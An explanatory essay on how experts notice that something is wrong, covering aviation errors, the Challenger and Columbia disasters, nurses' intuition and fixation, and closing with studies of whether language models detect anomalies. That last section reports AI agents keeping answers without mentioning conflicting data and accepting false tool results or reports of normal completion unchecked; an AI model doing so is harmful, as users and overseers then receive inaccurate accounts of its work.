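An error that did no harm can still be dangerous. Flight Safety Australia's *The myths of pilot error* gives examples such as entering the wrong weight or altitude and repeating an instruction back incorrectly. Such errors usually do no harm because another pilot, a controller or a warning system catches them. In 1987 and 2008, airline crews whose preparations had been interrupted took off without extending the flaps, which give a wing enough lift at low speed. The warning that should have alerted them wasn't working on either aircraft. The 2008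 crash killed 154 people. The crews had forgotten a simple step they had carried out thousands of times, and with a working warning they would probably have corrected the error before leaving the ground.

All this makes skill at judging severity harder to study than skill at noticing. A laboratory test can show whether the nurse was right to suspect an infection, but when a pilot leaves an error alone and lands safely, the landing doesn't show whether the pilot judged the error correctly or was lucky. Researchers would need many similar flights, including some in which the crew corrected the error, to tell the difference. The interview studies have no comparisons of this kind. They describe well what experts consider when judging severity, but contain very little on how often those judgements are right.

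### How much evidence is enough?

Someone who suspects trouble still has to decide whether to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, distinguishes between how well a person can tell danger from safety, called sensitivity, and how much evidence they require before raising the alarm, called the criterion.

Suppose two fire officers score every scene for how dangerous it looks. Harmless scenes score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Both officers are equally good at telling the scenes apart. One raises the alarm at any score above 0.5, and so catches 93% of dangerous scenes but also gives a false alarm at 31% of harmless ones. The other waits for a score above 1.5, and so catches only 69% of dangerous scenes but gives a false alarm at just 7% of harmless ones.

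If 10 scenes in every 1,000 are dangerous, the first officer catches about nine of them and gives 306 false alarms, while the second catches about seven and gives 66. The first officer's lower criterion therefore produces roughly 100 extra false alarms for each extra dangerous scene caught. It is worth using if missing a dangerous scene does more than 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The right criterion depends partly on how common danger is and how bad each kind of mistake would be, so an officer can't choose it from the evidence at the scene alone. People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false, and this calculation leaves out that harm.

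Firefighters seem to differ in which kind of error they risk. Catherwood, Edgar and colleagues (2012), in *Fire alarm or false alarm?!*, showed 50 firefighters a slide presentation of an incident and had another 16 search a smoke-filled training building. All then judged whether statements about the incident were true or false. In both exercises, one group tended to accept statements as true, which risks false alarms, and another tended to reject them, which risks misses. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how well they understood the situation.

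With only 16 people, the smoke exercise could easily have missed a modest difference in understanding. Judging a statement true or false is also quite different from ordering a crew out of a building. The researchers left open whether the same person leans the same way in different situations. If so, part of what looks like a judgement about stakes may be temperament. A more direct test would show firefighters the same ambiguous scene several times, sometimes with people trapped inside and sometimes with the building empty, and measure whether their criterion changed.

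### When anomalies become normal

People set their criterion partly from experience, which can mislead them if they get away with an error. Key Dismukes, a psychologist quoted in Flight Safety Australia, notes that investigators have blamed crews for flying into windshear, a sudden change in the wind, when another aircraft had landed safely a minute earlier. Both crews had the same information and made the same decision. The crew that landed had little reason to think it had made a mistake, and might well do the same again.

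Amalberti sees the same pattern in a study of fatal avalanches in the United States between 1972 and 2002. More than three-quarters happened where and when the danger was very high and largely predictable. Almost 70% of the groups who died included someone with considerable experience of winter mountains, a higher proportion than among groups who regularly went to such places. The groups who died were also more likely to have succeeded on the same or similar routes before. They were larger than usual and more often had a well-known leader, so past success may not have been the main cause, but it would at least have made the slope seem safer than it was.

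Organisations can make this mistake over many years, even when careful people review every step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced one example in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with a pair of rubber rings sealing each joint. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them. They investigated and concluded that the ring had enough margin to keep working and that the second ring would back it up, so flights continued. Later flights caused more damage, and each time the engineers found reasons to accept it.

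On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching because they feared the unusually cold weather would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. A joint failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

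Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, each decision seemed reasonable given the earlier ones, and damage that would have alarmed the designers at the start gradually became part of what engineers expected to find, and so part of the frame described in the previous section. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

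The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. If every flight had carried a one-in-fifty chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 62%. The damaged rings were better evidence about the risk than the safe landings, because they showed that the joint was not working as designed.

Nuclear operators also have to run plants with known faults. It is dangerous to accept a fault because nothing bad has happened yet, without understanding why. An operator who knows that a pump is out of service can predict the readings and will notice if they differ. The shuttle engineers didn't understand the rings well enough to predict reliably when they would fail.

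NASA made a similar mistake with Columbia, which was lost in 2003. The shuttle's design rules didn't allow debris to strike it, but pieces of insulating foam regularly broke off its fuel tank during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas got into the damaged wing, and all seven astronauts died.

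The board, which drew on Vaughan's work, found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. That was a much higher criterion for raising the alarm, and the engineers could not meet it without the pictures.

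## When can an expert's sense that something is wrong be trusted?

The engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's wing were right to worry, but nobody knew that at the time. People deciding whether to act on an expert's unease usually can't wait to see whether the expert was right, and the expert often can't explain the feeling. Kahneman and Klein suggest paying less attention to how strong the feeling is and more to whether the expert could have learned to recognize when something is wrong.

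### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein start from Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. On this view, a nurse recognises a sick baby in much the same way as anyone recognises that a friend looks tired. An intuition can therefore be skilled only if the situation contains cues that reliably go with whatever the expert is judging, and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

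Burning buildings probably give early signs that they will collapse, even if nobody has listed them all. Share prices are different, because if public information could predict that a share would rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Long-term political forecasting seems just as hopeless. When Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for about 15 years, they were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

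The cues don't have to be right every time. A good poker player loses many hands, but practice still improves the player's bets. A single false alarm or dramatic success doesn't show whether a nurse's sense of trouble is reliable.

Even where good cues exist, an expert may not have had the chance to learn them. An experienced fire commander has seen many house fires but probably not a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding around its steel. Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the early twentieth century, one physician often had a feeling that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

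Acting on a hunch can make it harder to find out whether the hunch was right. If a doctor gives antibiotics to a baby who seems unwell and the baby recovers, the recovery doesn't show whether the baby had an infection. A blood test can, so intensive care nurses can learn from their false alarms as well as their successes. A fire commander who pulls his crew out of a building gets the clearest feedback if it collapses. If it stays standing, he may never find out whether they were in danger.

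Because the conditions depend on the task, the same person can have excellent intuition about one task and poor intuition about another. In a review, James Shanteau listed professions in which experienced people performed well, including test pilots and livestock judges, and others in which they performed poorly, including stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors may be good with figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is typical. A surgeon's excellent record in routine operations is therefore only weak evidence that the surgeon's hunches can be trusted in a rare one.

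### Why confidence misleads

Kahneman and Klein doubt that experts can feel the difference between their skilled intuitions and their other intuitions. Experts notice broken patterns in the external situation, but to know whether an intuition is sound, they would have to detect a pattern in the process that produced it, and people have little access to that process. A single answer comes to mind without effort and with no sign of where it came from.

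They give the example of Julie, a graduating university student who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her average grade, most people quickly think of one about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to average. People have answered an easier question, how impressive Julie's reading was, and converted the answer into a grade. They don't notice that they have done this, and they feel as if they know her grade.

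Confidence depends heavily on whether the evidence fits together, and much less on how good the evidence is. Suppose one baby in ten on a ward has an infection, and a certain sign is three times as common in infected babies as in healthy ones. A baby with this sign has a 25% chance of being infected. If a baby has three such signs, and each tends to appear independently of the others, the chance rises to 75%. But if the three signs always appear together, the second and third add no information, and the chance is still 25%. The story is equally coherent in both cases, so a nurse who didn't know the signs always appeared together could easily be far too confident.

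Kahneman had experienced this himself as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt sure that he knew each one and could predict how he would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even knowing this, he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this feeling the illusion of validity.

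Klein's experts seemed less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refused to judge matters outside their field, and a forecaster would readily say that someone at another weather station understood the local conditions better. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people learn the limits of their competence from clear feedback, standard methods and direct consequences for errors. Knowing those limits is a form of self-knowledge, but a forecaster can learn from past forecasts that hail is hard to predict without being able to tell which of today's forecasts is wrong.

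The two psychologists inferred the contrast between external and internal patterns from separate bodies of research, not from an experiment that measured both abilities in the same experts. Their conclusion therefore doesn't establish how large the gap is or whether it is equally large in every profession. They also describe the link between confidence and accuracy as not consistently high, so confidence may be a fair guide in some tasks.

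Checking an intuition takes effort, and people do it worse when they are busy with another demanding task. Experts may therefore be least able to check their own judgement in emergencies, when they most need to.

### Nurses' concern as a warning signal

A judgement can contain useful information even if the person making it can't tell how good it is. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician, which gave each test score the weight the clinician usually seemed to give it. The models were almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein explain that the clinicians were inconsistent and could reach different conclusions from the same evidence on different days. Their judgement still contained useful information,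 and the models removed some of the inconsistency.

A hospital warning system called CONCERN also uses experts' behaviour as a signal. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and record more than the rules require. This pattern is in the nurses' notes, but doctors don't readily see it. CONCERN uses it to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. It updates the estimate hourly and shows it to the whole clinical team as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name.

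Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in four American hospitals. They randomly assigned 37 units to display the score and 37 to continue usual care, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. Patients whose teams saw the score had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital. Before adjustment, there were about 5.5 deaths per 1,000 stays in the units with the score and 9.5 in the others. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the other group had nine, a difference the researchers adjusted for.

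They also reported that stays were 11.2% shorter with the score, but the averages they gave, 157.9 hours with it and 172.7 without, differ by only 8.6%. The risk of sepsis fell by 7.5%, and there was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or in readmissions within 30 days.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. Rossetti and colleagues think the system saved lives partly by getting patients there sooner, which is plausible. But some of the extra patients may not have needed to go, and the trial didn't count unnecessary transfers. It therefore can't provide the information about false alarms that the interview studies lack.

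The transfers also make the fall in deaths harder to interpret, because the researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who moved to intensive care and then died there counted as a transfer. Based on the trial's adjusted ratios, the units with the score had roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected. This counting rule could explain the whole fall only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, which is very unlikely, but it could explain part of it.

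In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that CONCERN would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. The trial didn't test this separately, because it combined the nurses' extra attention, an algorithm that interpreted it and an icon that everyone could see. Nurses in the other units were presumably just as worried about their patients, but their colleagues had no icon. A third group of units, with the same icon based only on pulse, blood pressure and similar readings, would have shown how much the nurses' behaviour contributed.

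CONCERN also measures nurses' behavior rather than their feelings. A nurse may check a patient more often because of vague unease, because a doctor asked, or because the last blood pressure reading was plainly too low. The trial is good evidence that hospitals can save lives by making this kind of attention visible. It is weaker evidence about hunches that nurses can't explain, and it doesn't show whether nurses know which of their worries are justified.

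### What airline crews miss

Pilots miss many errors despite long training, good instruments and a colleague whose job includes catching their mistakes. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) reports 899 deviations from correct practice on 60 observed flights by three airlines, with between one and 38 per flight. Crews noticed and corrected only 18% of these deviations before they had consequences.

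Some of these deviations were probably sensible. In 137 cases, a pilot announced late, or not at all, that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. A pilot who is talking to air traffic control may reasonably delay that call. The overall figure is therefore low partly because the observers counted deviations like these, which may be one reason it is so far below Amalberti's estimate of how often people catch their own errors.

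Crews trapped some kinds of deviation more often than others. They trapped more than 35% of the 314 deviations in operating procedures, such as setting a system wrongly, and about 14% of the 194 deviations in using checklists. They trapped about 6% of the 391 deviations in monitoring, such as failing to confirm a new altitude or not watching the aircraft as it levelled off.

A pilot can see a wrongly set switch, and it may make the aircraft behave oddly. But if a pilot skips a check, the cockpit usually looks the same as if they had done it. The next day's flight is usually fine too, so pilots get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for learning. Berman and Dismukes suspect that pilots who rely on the autopilot may not realise when they have stopped monitoring it.

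Checking doesn't always help, because people tend to see what they expect. One captain, asked during a checklist whether an air supply was on, looked straight at the switch and answered "On" when it was off. Pilots also tended to stop monitoring when they were busiest. One crew was so absorbed in a steep descent that the monitoring pilot forgot to make the call at 1,000 feet above the airport.

Captains trapped 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers trapped only 12.1% of those that captains made. Berman and Dismukes attribute the gap to the difficulty of challenging a captain. Captains may also notice more because they are more experienced. The observers, seated behind the pilots, couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet, so the 18% is a minimum for what the crews noticed. Some pilots may have kept quiet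 because they judged the error harmless.

### Noticing one's own errors

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. In *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) analysed 245 reports that people in commercial aviation had sent to a confidential American safety database. She distinguished slips (carrying out the right plan wrongly) from lapses (forgetting a step) and mistakes (choosing the wrong plan). Few of the reports involved slips, probably because pilots had corrected most of them before there was anything to report. An air traffic controller had to step in for most lapses and mistakes.

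Such reports leave out the errors that pilots caught at once and those that nobody caught, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, but laboratory studies can. Alexander describes a 1984 study in which Carl Martin Allwood had 16 people think aloud while solving statistics problems. They caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one.

A person who makes a slip usually gets a result that differs from what they intended. A pilot who means to turn left but turns right will see the horizon tilt the wrong way. But if the pilot mishears the controller's "left" as "right", the aircraft will do what the pilot expects. The pilot has no mismatch to notice because the intention itself is wrong. The controller, who knows what the instruction was, can easily see the error.

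This may explain much of the contrast between external and internal patterns. People who catch their own slips are still noticing a broken pattern in the world, which also reveals something about themselves. To catch a mistake unaided, they would have to doubt a plan that seems to be working.

Nurses can also be poor at noticing their own errors. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, such as missed doses and wrong amounts. The nurses noticed none of them. This contrasts sharply with the neonatal nurses, but these nurses were doing a different job, and the hospital gave them little help. They worked from medication cards without rechecking them against the doctor's original orders, and when a wrong dose affected a patient, the illness seemed to explain the symptoms. With such poor feedback, skilled nurses might have done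 no better.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving a patient an opioid, the typical hospital staff member identified or avoided six of eight errors and hazards, but carried out only one of seven steps for double-checking the dose and other details. People who are reasonably alert to hazards around them may therefore still do little to check their own work, though skipping a step isn't the same as having faulty judgement.

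Expertise seems to affect which errors people catch more than whether they make errors. Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery at the edge of error*, studied senior physicians and trainees in critical care, in the laboratory and at work. Both groups made errors and detected and recovered from some of them. The senior physicians were better at detecting errors that showed up only when they combined several facts about a patient, and they corrected errors as soon as they noticed them. The trainees were more cautious and slower to correct errors, and the errors they caught were more often procedural.

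The senior physicians' advantage resembles that of the nurse who recognised the baby's sepsis. An error in treatment can also break a pattern, and knowing what the patient should look like may help a physician see it. If so, the improvement Patel and colleagues found is in an ability Kahneman and Klein already credit to experts. The results don't show that senior physicians are better at sensing when a diagnosis they feel sure about is wrong.

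### Fixation

People may stay sure of a judgment even as evidence against it builds up. *Behind Human Error*, a book on accidents in medicine, aviation and other complex work, defines fixation as a failure to revise an assessment despite opportunities to do so. The first assessment is often reasonable given what was known early on, but the person doesn't revise it when the situation changes or new evidence arrives.

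The book describes three patterns. In the first, people jump between many explanations but never consider the right one. In the second, they stick to a single explanation or plan and repeat the same action or check, even though they can see it isn't working. In the third, they believe everything is fine and explain away each sign that it isn't.

The trainee nurse who responded to the baby's falling temperature by turning up the incubator seems to fit the second pattern. But she may not have known what a falling temperature could mean, and *Behind Human Error* distinguishes fixation from lack of knowledge. To call her fixated, we would need to know that she could have recognised sepsis if she had seen the baby for the first time then.

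People tend to fixate on a wrong answer when early signs point strongly to it and later, weaker signs point to the right one. A way of thinking that usually works then misleads them. Doctors can also stop looking before the later signs appear, which researchers call premature closure. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians worked through written cases and got 52 of 111 diagnoses wrong, after viewing only about half of the technical findings available. Premature closure was the main cause of six of the eight wrong diagnoses in one case, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones, but it wasn't the leading cause in the other four cases.

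People can't take every anomaly seriously, because many alarms are false and someone who reconsiders everything at each new reading will never form a clear picture of what is happening. Explaining away an anomaly is often correct, as it was for the cruiser commander who doubted the report of a missile. After an accident, it is also hard to judge fairly which sign should have changed someone's mind, because knowing the outcome makes the important signs stand out.

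A correct explanation can also mislead. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) points out that when two things go wrong at once, people may blame all the symptoms on the first fault they find. Confirming that this fault exists won't reveal the other one, so the person has to ask whether it accounts for all the symptoms.

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested nuclear power crews on problems of this kind. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants faced two emergencies in training simulators, for a total of 38 cases. In one emergency, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor. The crews' efforts to restore it cooled the reactor's own water circuit, which changed the readings there. Meanwhile, a valve on that circuit was leaking, and the written procedures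 did not help the crews find the leak.

Most crews realised that the cooling could explain only part of the changes they saw and went on to find the leak, though they could easily have attributed all the changes to the cooling. To do this, they needed to know roughly how large an effect cooling should have on the readings, not just that it has one, so that they could see what was left over.

Some crews also noticed that they were looping through the same procedures, and found another route. They didn't need special insight into their own thinking to notice this, because they could see that the plant wasn't getting closer to the state it should be in.

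In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10%, struggled to identify the source of the problem. The figure might well be higher on an ordinary shift. The crews were in scheduled training sessions and knew that something would go wrong, so the sessions tested how well they understood a problem more than whether they would have become suspicious on their own. Even after noticing the leak, most crews in one version didn't recognise that they were free to start a safety system early, and they let conditions worsen until they reached a point where the instructions were more explicit.

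### Fresh eyes

According to *Behind Human Error*, a person or team usually escapes from a fixation when someone with a fresh view arrives. The newcomer hasn't explained away the earlier signs and has no plan to defend. Once the newcomer points out the right answer, it often seems obvious even to the people who had missed it.

The book cites research on this from the nuclear industry but gives no figures. Cases in which a team recovered can show who broke the fixation, but not how often a newcomer hears the team's explanation and accepts it.

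Being new to the situation is also not enough. The nurse who stopped at the incubator was new to it, but she also had years of experience, and the story doesn't show which mattered more. Newcomers also lack the team's accumulated knowledge. A newcomer to a nuclear control room who doesn't know which pumps are out of service may see trouble in normal readings.

Organisations can try to arrange for a fresh view in advance by bringing in someone with a different background, having part of the team form its own view separately, or appointing someone to argue against the group. The last two can work only if people feel able to speak, because a first officer who disagrees but keeps quiet doesn't help the captain.

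Klein developed a method called the premortem for teams that have no newcomer available. Team members describe their plan, imagine that it has failed disastrously, and spend two minutes writing down all the reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out their reasons, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein both recommend the method, citing research showing that people think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain. People can take part without doubting the plan, which is useful if doubt is as unreliable a signal as Kahneman and Klein believe. But a longer list of criticisms isn't necessarily better, and the team still has to judge which ones to act on.

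## Do language models notice when a situation is off-pattern?

Language models sometimes notice an anomaly and then carry on as if nothing were wrong. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells, along with data files for answering them. In some runs, they had deleted the relevant evidence without telling the agent. One question asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent wrote that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset, but still chose it because it was "the only option left".

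The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. That isn't always a mistake, because PECAM1 is a marker of those cells and the agents had no option to answer that the data were insufficient. When Zhang and Li added that option, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often. Even the 35% may overstate how often the agents would notice unprompted, because they were instructed to say whether the data supported their answer.

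Researchers can't directly observe whether a model becomes concerned, so they usually count it as noticing an anomaly if it mentions the anomaly or changes its behavior. This can miss information that the network has encoded but not used.

### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is under a language model's predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a text begins "The nurse took the baby's", and a model gives "temperature" a probability of 1 in 2 and "passport" 1 in 1,024. With base-2 logarithms, "temperature" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "passport" 10 bits.

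Surprisal, like a fire commander's prototype, reflects a great many ordinary cases, but it measures how unusual a token is in a text. This is often a poor guide to how unusual or dangerous an event is. A rare surname has high surprisal but is usually unimportant, and a report of a plane crash may consist almost entirely of predictable words.

Surprisal also works badly for detecting gradual changes, because the better a model predicts a trend, the less surprising each new step is. Suppose a baby's chart shows temperatures of 37.2, 37.0, 36.8 and 36.6 degrees. Each reading is ordinary, and only the steady fall is a warning. A model that has picked up the pattern from the first three readings might give 36.6 a probability of one in four, and a return to 37.2 a probability of one in 16. The fourth reading would then have a surprisal of 2 bits, compared with 4 bits for a return to 37.2.

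The readings do contain evidence of illness, but finding it requires comparing two explanations. If each of the three falls is twice as likely in a baby who is becoming ill as in a healthy one, together they are eight times as likely, which would raise a 1% suspicion of illness to about 7%. Surprisal can't show this because it comes from a single overall prediction. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) makes a related criticism of using surprisal in autonomous systems, that it is calculated one observation at a time and doesn't track whether the system is learning anything.

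In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a similar signal could catch false premises, using five small models and 1,000 questions posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The signal was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which would be lower if the models were less certain when answering the flawed questions. It barely separated flawed from sound questions, scoring between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity scored between 0.69 and 0.78. That activity therefore contained some information about the false premises that didn't affect how fluently the models answered.

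A language model could still notice the falling temperature by writing in its reasoning trace that the temperature has dropped at every reading. That sentence becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next token, so "infection" may become a likely word even though no single reading made it likely. The experiments described below didn't include a slow trend of this kind, so they don't show how often current models would write one down without being asked.

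### Familiar cases with a changed detail

Language models learn many typical cases from their training text, and they may recognise one too readily. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain. They altered 30 riddles like this and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, usually because they found a trick that wasn't there. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version.

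A group of 100 adults showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. Someone who takes every question literally will get the altered riddles right without noticing the change, so these scores don't show that people are better at noticing it. When the models were run without their reasoning modes, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered most of the altered riddles correctly.

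Familiarity also seems to affect models that can analyse data at length. In other runs, Zhang and Li edited the files so that the evidence supported a different answer. The Claude agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Distrusting data that contradict well-established biology can be sensible, as when the nurse with the test strip distrusted a reading. But in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

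For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, and the familiar names had probably led them to rely on what they already knew. Without the names, the agents had no expectation for the data to violate, so the 93% doesn't measure how often they notice anomalies.

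*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, an unfinished study by Chauhan (2026), shows an agent acting on one anomaly and disregarding another. The agent received measurements from simulated worlds with slightly altered laws of physics. In one world, gravity weakened with distance faster than Newton's law allows. The agent saw that the orbit was slowly turning, which wouldn't happen under Newton's law, and rejected the law. In another, its analysis suggested that air resistance rose more steeply with speed than in the simplest textbook formula, but it chose the textbook formula because it was simpler.

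These results bear on a general argument that language models can't notice anything about the world. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the models follow patterns in how words go together and have no representation of what is true. They describe text generation as a random walk from token to token that gives true continuations no special status. The riddle errors fit this description. But the agents that worked with coded gene names couldn't have found the answer in familiar phrases, and they still followed the evidence in nearly every run. The random walk also describes only how the software chooses tokens, not how the network computes their probabilities, which could include comparing a measurement with what a theory predicts.

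Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that outside constraints can ground an answer, and these agents had real files and could run code. Their argument may therefore apply better to a model that answers from memory than to an agent with tools.

### What should be there

The commander at the plastics factory noticed that white smoke had failed to appear. A missing event has no token, so it has no surprisal of its own, but it may raise the surprisal of the next token. In the list "Monday, Tuesday, Thursday", "Thursday" is surprising because it stands where "Wednesday" should be. But a doctor's note can mention a patient's allergy in any of several places, so a note that leaves it out may still read smoothly.

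Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three of the models also had to find inserted lines, and did far better at that. The researchers suggest that this is because of attention, the mechanism by which a network finds relevant earlier tokens, since a gap contains no tokens to find. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but a visible marker would make the task easier even if the explanation were wrong.

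Those models are old, and some of them did well when they could reason first. In a test of finding numbers missing from sequences, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.2% without reasoning and 95.4% with it. The reasoning traces were often several times as long as the document, perhaps because the models were rebuilding it line by line. Attention may make absences hard to spot, but a model can compensate by writing out what should be there.

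A model checking a document for omissions usually has no complete copy to compare it with. AI-written notes of medical consultations, for example, often leave out facts that came up. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked language models to check such notes against transcripts, and measured how often a model rated a flawed note below a correct version of the same note. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when a note contained added or altered information. When a fact was missing, even models told to check for completeness scored only 0.54 to 0.63. The best of these completeness checks flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of notes without any.

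The results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such prompt flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of those without. Unlike the earlier designs, it also let the model reason before answering, so the list may not explain the whole gain. But the list gave the model specific things to look for, somewhat like the commander's expectations about the smoke.

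Expert firefighters form such expectancies without being told to, but there is less evidence that language models do. *Agon* (2026) describes a failure of its own autonomous research system. A robot-control program never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet the system accepted reports that every attempt had finished normally. It also accepted videos in which the robot's gripper closed on empty air. The paper concludes that the system had no model of what to expect.

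That may go too far. A language model could probably say, if asked, that a robot learning to pick things up should sometimes touch them. The system may never have produced that expectation and compared it with the results. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) similarly argues that an agent has to generate its own predictions if surprise is to guide what it investigates. One developer's account of failures can't show how often this happens. A proper test would record an agent's predictions before it saw the results.

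### Faulty instruments

Agents depend on tools much as nurses depend on test strips. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents with tools that appeared to work but returned wrong results. In one task, an agent had to find the shop with the highest revenue. The tool returned the right amount but the wrong shop's name, and the agent could still check the original table, which was correct.

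On 34 numerical tasks with the same agent software, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell from 100% to 32%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 100% to 68%. GPT-5.4-mini adopted the false results it received without any check or comment 79% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 26% of the time.

Many of these false results did not look odd. Revenue of $450,000, for example, is equally plausible for either shop. To catch the error, an agent had to check results habitually or know something about how the tool might fail. The test therefore measures routine checking more than the ability to sense that something is wrong.

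Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its work helped less than having it redo the task. With the faulty tool, the model succeeded on 89% of tasks in a single pass. It succeeded on 90% when told to verify its first answer in a second pass, and on 97% when it also had a checklist of common errors. When it redid the tasks from the start, it succeeded on all of them. The tool had corrupted only one result, so the second attempt could use correct data even if the model suspected nothing.

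In further tests, the tool kept producing errors, and Tao and Yin found 101 runs in which agents ran a check but still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned a corrupted result. The nurse who doubted her test strip avoided this problem by using a laboratory test, which couldn't fail in the same way. These experiments show that models can check their tools when asked and sometimes do so unprompted, but they don't test whether a model can identify which of its tools is likely to be wrong, or how.

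### Questioning the task

The task itself may also be the anomaly. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The website Arena reports results for 88 model configurations, which clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before late 2025, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time.

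At least some models question a nonsensical task without being told to look for nonsense. The large differences between otherwise capable models suggest that this depends on how developers train them. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive. However, the benchmark contains only nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

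Plausible mistakes are harder for models to catch. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on flawed premises. On average, the models detected the flaw in 52% of cases, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 60%. Detection was the main difficulty, since a model that detected a flaw could usually locate it and respond sensibly. The trainee nurse had the same difficulty, and might well have known what to do about an infection if she had suspected one.

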